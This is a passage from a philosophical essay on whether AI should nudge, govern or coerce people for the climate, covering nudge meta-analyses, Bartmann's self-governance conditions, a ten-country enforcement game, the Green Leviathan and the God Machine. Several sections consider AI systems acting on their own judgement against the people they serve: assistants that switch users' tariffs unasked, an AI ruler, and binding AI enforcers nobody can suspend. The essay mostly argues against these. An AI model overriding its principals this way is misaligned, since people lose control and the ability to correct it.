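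The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, who pooled 447 results from 212 publications on all kinds of nudges. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about two thirds of people who had not been nudged. But researchers are more likely to publish a nudge that worked than one that failed, which inflates the average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many failures were missing and recalculated the average, which fell to 0.04. For environmental nudges it fell from 0.48 to 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.25. The estimate was zero for nudges that only provide information. It was 0.12 for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, but the evidence for these was inconclusive.

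Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used a different method in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and also found an average effect close to zero, though they made an exception for defaults.

Some nudges can work even if the average effect is zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argued that averaging such different studies produces a meaningless number. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that 91% of the published estimates are positive, yet both corrected models imply almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones. This is partly because the models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around the average, and treat the missing negative results as unpublished. The published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Replication Index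 estimates an average effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60, when it looks only at positive results and corrects for selection.

That figure describes only the nudges that pushed in the intended direction, and a minister about to try a new one does not know whether it will be among them. Some of the variation also comes from how researchers measured the results. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the dish got the same maximum score, which made the difference look much larger. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80.

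For a highly capable AI, however, the variation may matter more than the average. Replication Index calculates that true effects in Maier's model vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If an AI tried ten unrelated nudges drawn from that distribution, the best one would have an effect of about 0.5 on average, although the average nudge does almost nothing. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the AI can measure each effect accurately and that the differences come from the nudges themselves. The AI would also have to experiment on people all the time to find the best nudges.

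Even so, a nudge that works well in a trial may save very little carbon. The case for green defaults is fairly good, but none of this evidence suggests that nudges could deliver much of the 45% cut in emissions that UNEP's lowest scenario requires by 2035.

### Whether nudges bypass reasoning

Coeckelbergh objects that nudges bypass people's reasoning. This applies well to defaults, since someone who stays on the green tariff because she never got round to leaving it has not decided anything. He also thinks nudging treats citizens as irrational children. Defenders of nudging promise to serve people's own ends, but in practice the nudger judges what those ends are.

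The standard reply is that no arrangement is neutral. A menu has to list something first, and an electricity company has to put customers who don't choose a tariff on one. Sunstein, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, adds that nature, the weather and custom also nudge people, so objecting to nudging as such is pointless.

The philosopher Marius Bartmann accepts that every arrangement of choices influences people, but denies that this shows nudging to be permissible. If so, anyone who designs an arrangement has to justify it, and so does anyone who could change it but leaves it alone. This increases the designer's burden. It applies equally to an AI that makes green power the default and to a company that has always supplied coal power to customers who don't choose.

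There is also some evidence that nudges work even when people know about them. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or whether anyone tells them about the nudge. If that is right, an AI could disclose its nudges without making them much less effective, but they would have little effect on people who do not want what it is steering them towards. A nudge might get the family in the draughty house to insulate their loft, since they have already decided to. It would do much less to reduce their flights to the beach, which they take knowingly and without regret.

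### Questions specific to climate nudges

Helena Siipi and Polaris Koi define a climate nudge as a nudge that helps limit climate change and is introduced at least partly for that reason. They argue that such nudges raise several ethical questions that health nudges raise less sharply or not at all.

One issue is whether people should be told a nudge's purpose. A commuter may notice that a travel app keeps suggesting the bicycle and assume the aim is to improve her health rather than protect the climate. Someone who rejects climate policy might welcome a nudge for his health and resent the same nudge for the climate. He is free to refuse only if he can tell which options conflict with his values. Yet announcing the purpose may make the nudge less effective with such people. Siipi and Koi do not think openness must always take priority, given how serious climate change is. That is hard to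 accept for an AI used by billions, because hiding its purpose from everyone would also prevent anyone from challenging that purpose.

People don't always know which behaviour is best for the planet, and those who try to live more greenly sometimes replace a habit with a worse one. Siipi and Koi see this as a reason for experts to nudge people towards particular actions rather than towards greenness in general. An AI could be very good at working out which actions are best, but an error in a default would affect everyone on it, not just one household as an individual's mistake would.

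Green defaults can also burden poorer customers, who are more likely to stay on a default and least able to afford it if green electricity costs more. People who are stressed or less educated are also less likely to notice a nudge, and so less likely to resist it. An AI that sought the largest response for the least effort might concentrate its nudges on these groups without anyone intending it. Cutting the price of green electricity would help, though that would no longer be a pure nudge.

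Siipi and Koi also worry that small improvements may delay larger ones by persuading people that they have done their share. Researchers have traced nearly two thirds of global carbon emissions to ninety industrial corporations. An AI that focused on those corporations' customers would need to explain why it had not started with the corporations.

### Nudging as self-governance

Bartmann thinks that AI-powered climate nudging can be permissible if it is a form of self-governance, in which a society in effect nudges itself. He sets three conditions:

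- Symmetry: the people who introduce or approve the nudge, directly or through representatives, are the same people it may affect.
- Democracy: the nudge has a mandate from public debate and approval.
- Transparency: anyone can, in principle, identify the nudge and find out how it works.

Schönau meets all three conditions. The residents debated the green default, voted for it, knew about it and could opt out. They openly used their own inertia to help them stick to a choice they had made, much as a person might put her running shoes by the door.

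Bartmann's AI example is Google Flights, which shows the estimated emissions of each flight, puts a green badge on those with much lower emissions than usual, and lists trains where they exist. Since this is a private service that people can choose not to use, he thinks the democracy condition does not really apply and transparency matters all the more. This seems too generous, because most choice engines will probably belong to companies, and the freedom to go elsewhere means little if a few assistants handle most people's bookings. A company that ranks journeys for hundreds of millions of travellers would face weaker requirements under Bartmann's test than the council of Schönau, even though it has more influence.

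Personalisation makes transparency harder as well. Anyone could describe the Schönau default in a sentence, but an AI might show every traveller a different list and change it each week. A traveller who read a published account of its general method still wouldn't know why the train came first on her list this morning. Citizens could not vote on ten million separate lists, but they could vote on the aim, the damage per tonne that the engine assumes and the techniques it may use. They could also appoint auditors to check samples of what it shows people. Something close to self-governance seems possible with these limits.

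The symmetry condition has more radical consequences. No AI is among the people it nudges, so it can meet the condition only by carrying out what they or their representatives have approved. Mills (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, similarly holds that responsibility stays with humans even when a machine arranges the choices. An AI that rearranged people's options because it had decided by itself that they needed correcting would not meet the condition, even if it were right about the planet. Bartmann's argument therefore supports using AI as a tool to help people keep to a policy they have chosen, not as a wiser agent that corrects them whether or not they asked.

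The conditions also leave out many of the people with the most at stake. Neither residents of low-lying islands nor people not yet born can vote in Schönau. A rich town that voted openly to make coal power its default would meet all three conditions while harming people who had no say. Self-governance may justify a nudge to the people being nudged, but the people harmed by the emissions are owed a separate justification.

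### Assistants that act for people

An assistant that recommends a green tariff can easily become one that switches the user to it. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, tested how people feel about this in a field study of 305 participants and 23 everyday situations. Participants broadly accepted what the study calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even though they did not always see this as reducing their autonomy.

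This last finding has two possible explanations. People may dislike autonomous assistants for other reasons, such as fear of mistakes. Or they may be losing some control without recognising it as a loss, in which case their complaints would be a poor guide to when an assistant has gone too far. Either way, asking before acting takes an AI very little effort. If it asks "I can move you to the green tariff for €4 a month more, shall I?" instead of announcing that it has already made the switch, the customer still makes the decision.

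### People who stop choosing

*Brave New Nudge*, the Cosmos Institute's reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that a choice engine is dangerous mainly because it works. If the engine usually chooses better than its user, it makes sense for her to follow it. But the more she follows it, the less practice she gets at choosing, and the wider the gap between them grows. She can still refuse its advice, but she gradually loses the judgement that would make refusing worthwhile. Mill compared judgement to a muscle, and the paper applies that comparison to a lifetime of decisions.

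Cosmos Institute also asks who decides what counts as a mistake. A choice engine recommends what a person would choose if she were well informed and free of bias, so something has to decide whether her love of fast cars is a bias or a preference. If the engine decides, and its earlier recommendations have shaped her tastes, after ten years she may want whatever it recommends and feel that it understands her perfectly. This is a small-scale version of the problem with coherent extrapolated volition, where the idealised self may turn out to be a different person.

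Some of the evidence for this worry comes from schools. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams taken without it. The result shows that people can fail to learn a skill when a machine does the exercises for them, but not that adults who take advice about cars forget what they care about. A person who spends less time on tariffs may even have more time for decisions that matter to her.

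The danger depends on how much the engine does. Taking its advice on a car every eight years will not ruin anyone's judgement, but taking it on every meal, journey and purchase might. Unfortunately, advice on cars alone can do only a little for the planet, and the engine that could do the most would also leave people the least to decide.

Teaching people instead of steering them is one way to reduce the conflict. In *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation*, Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish nudges from "boosts", which build a person's own competence. Their boost used stickers, which they sent to Stockholm students to put near their fridges, stoves, sinks and showers. Scanning a sticker brought up a new tip each week, such as how to defrost a freezer. A boost works only if people cooperate, so it is much harder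 to impose than a nudge.

Siipi and Koi doubt that boosts are the most efficient choice for climate policy, because even informed people struggle to work out which product does less damage. That difficulty concerns facts, but choosing a car also involves values. An engine could calculate fuel use and emissions, show where its estimate of the damage comes from, and leave the woman to decide whether to pay €500 to spare strangers the harm.

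## Giving an AI power to make and enforce environmental rules

A choice engine may persuade one driver to pay €500 to avoid harming strangers, but another driver can still pay nothing. A binding rule can assure each driver that the other will pay too. A simple game shows how valuable that assurance is and when the rule becomes less welcome.

### Ten countries

Ten countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 units and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone therefore loses 2. It is also 2 worse off for cutting if the others cut:

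| Other countries that cut | Result if this country cuts | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

So no country cuts and all ten get 0, although each would get 7 if they all cut. An AI could explain this to all ten governments and they could fully agree, but the payoffs would stay the same.

Suppose an enforcer fines any country that fails to cut. Cheating saves 2, so if cheats are always caught, any fine above 2 makes cutting the better choice, and if everyone cuts, nobody pays the fine. If inspectors detect only half of the cheats, the fine has to be above 4. An AI that detected 95% could deter them with a fine of just over 2.1, so closer surveillance would allow milder punishment.

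This enforcer gives all ten countries what they want, because each would vote for mandatory cuts provided the others had to make them too. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding one more animal. His remedy was this kind of arrangement, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected".

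Countries can sometimes cooperate without an enforcer. If they play the game every year, they can agree to keep cutting emissions only while everyone else does. A cheat would then gain 2 in the first year and lose 7 in every later year. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using AI to design social and economic policies, points out that human communities have often developed their own norms for grazing, fishing and irrigation. But counting a neighbour's cows is easier than measuring a foreign country's emissions. And if the honest countries punish a cheat by going back to polluting, they hurt themselves as well.

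### A country that loses

Suppose that nine countries still gain 1 from each cut, but the tenth gains only 0.2, perhaps because it is cold and rich. If all ten cut, the tenth gains 2 from the cuts but loses 3 by making its own, a net loss of 1, so it makes no mistake by refusing. If the enforcer makes it cut anyway, the enforcer overrides that country for the sake of the other nine.

Overriding the tenth country may be justified, since it loses 2.8 by cutting, after its own small benefit, while the others gain 9. But the override needs a different justification from the enforcement that all ten wanted. Hardin's phrase doesn't distinguish the two, because a majority of nine can agree to coerce a tenth that has not agreed. Hardin's main concern was population growth, and he wanted societies to give up the freedom to breed. A couple who wanted a fourth child would have been in the tenth country's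 position.

The nine may be able to avoid the override by paying the tenth country to join. The tenth country gains 1.8 if it stays out while they cut and loses 1 if it joins, so it should accept any payment above 2.8. Each of the nine would pay about 0.31 and gain 1 from the tenth country's cut. Cheaper technology would also help. Once a cut costs less than 2, even the tenth country is better off if everyone cuts than if nobody does, and below 1 the other nine will cut without an enforcer.

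People who have not been born cannot pay a country to stop causing harm, although someone else could pay on their behalf. If nobody does, someone has to override the country or let the harm continue.

### The Green Leviathan

The ten countries only need an enforcer that can fine them for breaking an agreement they wanted. Coeckelbergh's Green Leviathan has much more power than that. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that life without government would be so violent that everyone has reason to submit to an absolute ruler. Coeckelbergh asks whether climate change calls for a similar authority over the whole planet.

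*Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (Ritter, 2022) reviews Coeckelbergh's book *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) and retells its opening story. An eco-terrorist leaves prison after twenty years and finds that his cause has won. The world is green and beautiful, but it is also a bigger prison, because smart technologies control and manipulate everyone in it.

Coeckelbergh compares the argument for such a regime to the Grand Inquisitor's speech in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. The Inquisitor holds that free will burdens people and that the Church is kind to relieve them of it. In the environmental version of the argument, humans cannot deal with freedom and would destroy their planet if left alone, so they delegate their decisions to an AI.

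This comparison fits some environmental problems much better than others. The family that puts off insulating its loft for three winters might be glad to have someone else decide. But the ten countries handle their freedom competently, and fail only because none of them can bind the others. Hobbes's argument fits them better, because his subjects accept a ruler to gain something that benefits them all. But the countries could get that benefit without giving anyone absolute power.

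Coeckelbergh sets out a dilemma. Laissez-faire preserves people's negative freedom but does little or nothing about the climate. Authoritarian rule might deal with the climate, but it would destroy negative freedom by coercing people and positive freedom by manipulating them. He calls the AI ruler science fiction and thinks we can avoid both extremes. One way is to combine a good deal of regulation with a good deal of liberty, as many European countries attempt to do.

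His other solution is to redefine freedom. Following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, he treats it as capability, meaning what people are actually able to do, such as live a long life, live with others and take part in politics. If seawater has made a farmer's fields too salty for rice, she may still have every legal right to grow it but be unable to. By this definition, a rule that limits other people's emissions can make her freer.

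The new definition is a good answer to laissez-faire, because it shows that leaving emitters alone protects their freedom but reduces other people's. It works less well against authoritarian rule. Suppose an AI finds that rationing flights would save the homes of a million people on low coasts. Those people could go on living where they were born, but some travellers could no longer visit their parents. The definition counts losing either ability as a loss of freedom but does not settle which matters more, so the conflict with the tenth country remains. An AI ruler could even adopt the definition and claim to have made people freer by keeping them healthy, which is the abuse of positive freedom that Berlin warned about.

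Coeckelbergh can reply that political participation is one of the capabilities, and an AI that ruled alone would take it from everyone. Nussbaum also holds that having plenty of one capability does not make up for lacking another. But then this ranking of goods, rather than the definition of freedom, rules out the Green Leviathan. Someone who ranks survival above political participation could use the same definition and disagree. I think redefining freedom mostly changes the question from how much freedom people should give up to whose opportunities should be limited and who decides.

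Coeckelbergh wants people to settle that democratically and globally, but Ritter doubts whether strong democratic institutions with global reach are politically possible.

### Earlier proposals for green authoritarian rule

Several writers argued for rule by environmental experts long before anyone suggested rule by an AI. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices ahead and expected authoritarian governments to replace them, though he disliked the prospect. The political scientist William Ophuls, who wrote the 1973 essay "Leviathan or Oblivion?", later argued that a society living within ecological limits would probably have to reserve power for people competent to use it well.

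David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith went furthest, in *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007). They wanted specially trained philosopher-ecologists either to govern or to advise an authoritarian government. It is hard to see how a country would find such people or keep them honest. An AI looks ideal for the job, which may be part of the appeal of giving one this power.

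All these writers thought that democracy was a large part of the problem. One common reason for this view, given in International IDEA's *Climate Change and Democracy*, is that parties seeking re-election every few years concentrate on short-term gains and voters' immediate interests. If elections are the main obstacle, governments that don't have to win them should do better.

### How autocracies and democracies perform

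Autocracies don't seem to do better than democracies on climate policy. In *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus*, Lindvall and Karlsson (2024) reviewed 72 articles and book chapters on the correlation between democracy and climate performance, and none gave evidence that autocracies perform better on climate policy. Democracies tend to adopt better climate policies and laws, but the evidence that they cut emissions more is weak. *Democracy is Good for Climate Ambitions* (2021), a brief from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, cites an estimate that moving from the lowest levels of democracy to the highest is associated with 19% more commitment to climate policy.

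Democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, such as wealth, so comparisons between countries can mislead. Some researchers have therefore looked at what happens when a country changes its political system. In *Is Democracy the Answer to Intractable Climate Change?*, Chesler, Javeline and colleagues (2023) used a weighted combination of other countries to estimate what emissions in democratising countries would have been if they had not democratised. They found that movement towards democracy had no significant effect on emissions.

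Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, studied shifts toward autocracy in 160 countries between 1991 and 2022. They counted a shift when a country fell by at least 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. In their main model, countries that shifted adopted about 2% more climate policies than expected and emitted about 0.5% more greenhouse gas per person, but neither difference was statistically significant. Bernauer and Böhmelt warn that they measured whether governments adopted policies, not whether they dismantled them, so a government that kept its climate laws but stopped enforcing them could look unchanged.

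Democracies also look greener than they are because they import goods that other countries pollute to make. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025) examined 161 countries from 1990 to 2015 in *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies*. In the most democratic countries, domestic emissions were about 1.75 tonnes per person lower when this offshoring was high than when it was low. In the least democratic, the difference was about 0.75 tonnes. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some of the democratic advantage disappears when emissions are counted globally.

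The evidence on other kinds of environmental damage is mixed. An older paper, *Democracy and the Environment: An Empirical Assessment*, linked democracy to more deforestation, carbon dioxide and soil erosion by water, but also to more protected land. Baragwanath and Gulzar (2026), in *Democracy and the Environment*, conclude from a survey of the research and new data that the correlation between democracy and environmental outcomes is weakly positive at best. They think "democracy" is too coarse a category, and that it matters more whether institutions give leaders the right incentives, good information and a long enough view. These conditions can arise in an autocracy, and they cite China, where state capacity and political incentives have together produced improvements in particular areas.

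Admirers of green authoritarianism usually have China in mind. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization, credits China's leaders with deciding to act because they saw the problem as existential. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that the country's carbon dioxide emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024, and were 3.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Electric vehicles made up a record 67% of passenger car sales in September.

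But part of the recent fall comes from the oil crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and China is still building coal plants at close to a record rate while the existing ones run for fewer hours. China also missed its target of cutting emissions per unit of economic output by 18% between 2020 and 2025. Live Science's *China's carbon emissions may have reached a critical turning point* quotes Myllyvirta's estimate that they fell by 12%. A government that doesn't face elections can still face pressure from the coal industry. Beeson (2017) observes in *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative* that serious environmental policies hurt powerful vested interests even in an economy as state-led as China's.

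The record of human governments gives no reason to think that removing voters' power would by itself help the environment. *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions* links local and regional democracy within autocracies to lower emissions in the long term, which is some evidence that participation helps even under autocracy. A defender of AI rule can say that none of this evidence is about AI. Human autocrats want to stay in power, have ties to the coal industry and hear mostly what their subordinates think they want to hear, and an AI might have none of these faults. The case for AI rule would then depend on the AI's special qualities.

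### Whether intelligence is what is missing

The special quality defenders usually have in mind is intelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a paper from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, disputes that more intelligence would solve problems like climate change. It argues against the claim that we should build superintelligence as fast as possible because it will fix the climate, even if the energy needed to build it makes climate change worse for now.

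The argument is that bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, each suited to a different way of life, so it is better to think of intelligence as many separate dimensions than as a single scale. An AI could far exceed us on some dimensions but lack the abilities a particular problem requires. A system with the maximum of every ability might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to be useful. A more limited system might be feasible sooner, but it might not have the right abilities.

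According to the paper, problems like climate change have proved so hard partly because solving them requires coordination on a massive scale among people and organisations that habitually act in their own short-term interest. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and be affordable in the time available. Such a solution may not exist, in which case no AI could find it, however intelligent.

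The paper's doubts about how near such AI is are now outdated. It cites the "surprising cognitive deficits" of the systems of its time and says there is no good reason to assume that fluency in language will lead to scientific creativity. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Nobody has yet shown an AI that is superior in everything the paper lists, including social skills and general wisdom, but it is no longer reasonable to treat very capable AI as remote.

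The argument about coordination still holds despite this progress. Unlike a mathematical proof, a climate agreement needs governments to accept it and keep to it. In the first version of the ten-country game, everyone already knows the best outcome. In the second, the tenth country still loses 1, however capable the enforcer is, unless someone changes its costs or pays it.

However, an AI that invented a cheap enough clean fuel could bring the cost of a cut below 1, and then nine of the ten countries would need neither persuading nor forcing. The Stellenbosch paper accepts that an AI might find a cheap and quick solution to climate change, but sees a significant chance that it won't. Inventing such a solution is probably the most attractive way for a very capable AI to help the planet, since the AI would need no power over anyone.

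Making rules also requires predicting how people will respond to them. Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who calls people "the greatest uncertainty in climate change" because, unlike air molecules, they obey no known physical laws that would let her predict their behaviour. A better model of human behaviour would reduce that uncertainty, but people also change their behaviour when they learn what a ruler expects. If an AI bans wood stoves, some families may buy heat pumps and others may burn rubbish in the garden. Even a very intelligent AI's rules would need revising, so people would need a way to report rules that go wrong.

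### Agreements that an AI could help people make and keep

A more hopeful reply to the Stellenbosch argument is that, if coordination is what is missing, AI might provide it by designing agreements that humans have not thought of, checking that everyone complies, and enforcing them without favouritism.

Small experiments show that an AI can learn to help groups cooperate. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had networked groups of people play a cooperation game for real money. In some groups, an AI "social planner" recommended which players should form or break connections. By the end, people in these groups cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections stayed fixed. The AI learned to encourage uncooperative players to cooperate by moving them into small groups of cooperative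 neighbours, a more conciliatory strategy than the obvious one of isolating them.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI more direct power. The AI divided resources from a common pool among players, who could keep them or return them with interest. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used them to train the AI to maximise the players' total return. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, reports that real people earned more under the AI than under simpler rules, such as giving freely to everyone. The AI was more generous when the pool was full, and temporarily gave less to players who had kept everything for themselves.

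Both systems found milder rules than a human ruler might have chosen. But the researchers had already decided what the AI should aim for, and the players had volunteered. People could dispute the aim of maximising the total return. In the ten-country game, the total is 55.8 if only nine countries cut and 62 if all ten do, so an AI with this aim would force the tenth country to cut and would have no reason to compensate it.

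*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, a simulation of climate negotiations in which AI agents represent regions of the world that trade, negotiate and choose how much to cut their emissions. People can use it to compare ways of negotiating. The simulation can guarantee that regions keep their promises by blocking any action that would break one. This leaves out the hardest part of a real agreement, enforcement, because nobody can block a government from burning coal in the same way.

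Checking compliance is more promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is about treaties to control AI, but one of its points applies generally: even when a grave threat gives rivals reason to cooperate, they may do so only if they can verify that the others are complying. Coeckelbergh mentions that AI can already help track deforestation and process carbon emissions data. If an AI that every side trusted could measure emissions from each power station, a country would no longer have to wonder whether others were cheating while it made cuts.

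But countries' current pledges add up to at most a third of the cut that UNEP's lowest scenario requires by 2035, so better verification would not close most of the gap. An AI would also have to help countries pledge larger cuts, which they might do if they could rely on one another.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, binding a country or company to a course of action in advance. To enforce their environmental targets, for example, ten governments could give an AI control over their tariffs, with instructions to raise them against any member that misses its target. The threat would be believable because no minister could call it off before an election.

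The same paper warns that such commitments can backfire badly by preventing anyone from stepping in during a crisis, or by enabling extortion and brinkmanship. If the AI mistook wildfire smoke for illegal coal burning, ten economies might suffer before anyone could stop it. A country with a large forest could also instruct its own AI to burn the forest down unless the other countries paid, and they would have to take the threat seriously. Allowing appeals and letting humans suspend penalties would reduce the first danger but would also make the commitment less firm.

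None of these uses requires a Green Leviathan. An AI can propose a treaty, measure compliance and apply penalties the members have chosen, while governments decide what the treaty should contain. The AI would still override a member that changed its mind, but that member would have agreed to the arrangement and the terms for leaving it.

### Who bears the burden

Someone has to decide how much each country must cut, and a rule that looks neutral can be very unequal. If an AI ordered everyone to cut their emissions by 45%, the average American would still emit more than forty times as much over a lifetime as the average Nigerian, by Bressler's figures. The Nigerian might have to give up the electricity needed to run a fridge.

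The AI would also have to decide which country should pay for the emissions from traded goods, which even accurate measurement cannot settle. If a factory in Vietnam burns coal to make washing machines for Germany, the AI could charge the emissions to Vietnam, where they occur, or to Germany, where people use the machines. Bernauer and colleagues found that democracies offshore more of their pollution, so counting emissions only where they occur would tend to favour democratic importers and penalise the countries that supply them.

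Coeckelbergh asks whether AI for climate is "a neo-colonial hobby" or an attempt at authoritarian control, and answers that much depends on the context and how it is done. The colonial concern has a precedent in the Serengeti, where the British colonial government moved Maasai herders out at the end of the 1950s to make a national park, although the herders had done very little of the damage that worried conservationists. Malawian farmers could see an AI built in California or Beijing in much the same way if it told them to stop clearing land, particularly if its makers continued to travel by plane.

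But poor countries may also have the most to gain from a strong enforcer. Most of the deaths that Bressler predicts from rising temperatures are in low- and lower-middle-income countries, which have little power to make rich emitters change. An AI that compelled the United States to cut its emissions for the sake of Bangladesh would have the opposite effect to colonial rule. Whether global enforcement is neo-colonial therefore seems to depend on which countries have to give something up, whether anyone compensates the poor ones, and whether they had a say in writing the rule. Malawi might reasonably object even to a formula that favoured it if it could not change the formula later.

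## Preventing bad decisions by acting directly on the mind

In a 2012 article, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined the God Machine, a computer that acts on people's decisions before they can carry them out. This would make its rules impossible to break, unlike environmental laws, which anyone willing to risk the penalty can break.

### How the machine works

*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the God Machine, which monitors all the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget about it.

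Suppose a man picks up a bottle of poison, meaning to kill his brother for an inheritance. A machine changes his intention, and he puts the bottle back, believing he has had second thoughts. The machine would not have intervened if he had only planned to steal his brother's watch, because it prevents only serious wrongs. Persson and Savulescu restrict the machine in this way because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

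They doubt that anyone will build such a machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use the idea to find out whether there is a good reason for the revulsion most people feel at it.

### The case for moral enhancement

The machine grew out of a larger project, which Persson and Savulescu set out in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that technology has made people far more powerful without making them any better. As a remedy, they propose moral enhancement, which means strengthening people's motivation to do what is right, if necessary with drugs or other biomedical treatment.

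Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, traces Persson and Savulescu's argument to their fear of "ultimate harm", humanity's destruction of itself. Some of the dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons, are deliberately destructive, while others, including climate change and antibiotic resistance, come largely from apathy. Persson and Savulescu think that sympathy responds too much to suffering people can see and too little to distant or future suffering, which is most of what climate change will cause. They also think that the capacity for sympathy is partly biological, because women on average have more of it than men, and that biomedical treatment might therefore increase it.

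Stronger sympathy could solve some problems that better information cannot. On the wood-burning street, a family gains $270 by burning wood and does $570 of harm to its neighbours. If it cared about a neighbour's dollar half as much as its own, it would give up the stove without an agreement or a fine.

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that any safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to take it. They have since moved away from this position. Gibson suggests that compulsion may be unnecessary. If behaviour spreads like an infection, enough people volunteering for enhancement could protect everyone else, as vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated. This seems more promising for reducing flying than for preventing terrorism, since people copy their neighbours' holiday choices, while a single unenhanced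 terrorist could still release a virus.

Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), doubts that drugs could make people morally better. Whisky may give a man the courage to do the right thing once, and ecstasy may make him compassionate, but neither makes him respond to the right reasons. He might be just as brave in a bad cause, or feel so warmly towards his friends that he neglects strangers. Persson and Savulescu reply that they want people to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, but a drug that did this would be hard to design.

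The God Machine would not meet it either. Persson and Savulescu say the machine is not a moral enhancement, because it leaves people's motives unchanged and stops them from acting on some of those motives.

### The freedom to fall

The British philosopher John Harris favours most other kinds of human enhancement but has been the most persistent critic of moral enhancement. His main objection, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010), comes from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made mankind "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". God could have made people unable to fall, but then they would not have been free. Harris concludes that virtue requires the freedom to fall, because nobody deserves credit for doing what they have to do.

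Harris thinks people should rely on education, law and science, which have already done a lot to reduce racism. He also wants to enhance people's intelligence. He lists climate change with asteroids and new diseases as threats that moral enhancement cannot address, because they do not come from malice. But moral enhancement might help with climate change, because people who understand the problem and do nothing about it may care too little about its victims even if they feel no malice towards anyone.

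Harris writes that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival. A person may make that choice about his own survival. But when a murderer is free to murder, somebody else dies, and much environmental damage also harms people other than those who cause it.

Persson and Savulescu answer the point about virtue with an example based on a paper by Harry Frankfurt. A woman considers the reasons for and against something and decides to do what is right. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced her to make the same decision if she had been about to choose wrongly, but it never fires. She could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems to deserve as much praise as a person without the mechanism, because she acted for exactly the same reasons. If so, moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. People whom the God Machine never has to stop would be in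 her position.

### The locked room

Harris replied that she is like someone in a room who doesn't know the door is locked. She may be happy to stay, but she isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu accept that she isn't free to leave, but say she still stays freely, because the lock plays no part in her decision. Suppose she wonders whether the door is locked but doesn't check, because she wants to stay anyway. It would be odd if her staying freely depended on a fact she has freely chosen not to find out.

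Harris also argued that giving up the requirement of alternatives means giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu deny this. If the woman ought to stay, she has to be able to stay, but she needn't be able to leave.

Harris's rejoinder, *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016), describes losses that people might never discover. The government secretly cancels a man's passport, and he never tries to travel. A seriously ill woman hoards painkillers so that she can end her life if it becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. The machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he dies before he has occasion to speak it. Harris thinks each of these people has lost something.

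He is surely right about that, but it does not refute the example of the mechanism that never fires. Persson and Savulescu are mainly discussing whether someone deserves credit for what she did, whereas Harris is discussing what she was able to do. She can deserve praise for a choice even if she had already lost another option. Moreover, the man with the passport was entitled to what he lost, whereas Persson and Savulescu deny that anyone is entitled to the option of torturing a child. Harris's examples give no reason to think otherwise.

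### Learning, slavery and the elected assembly

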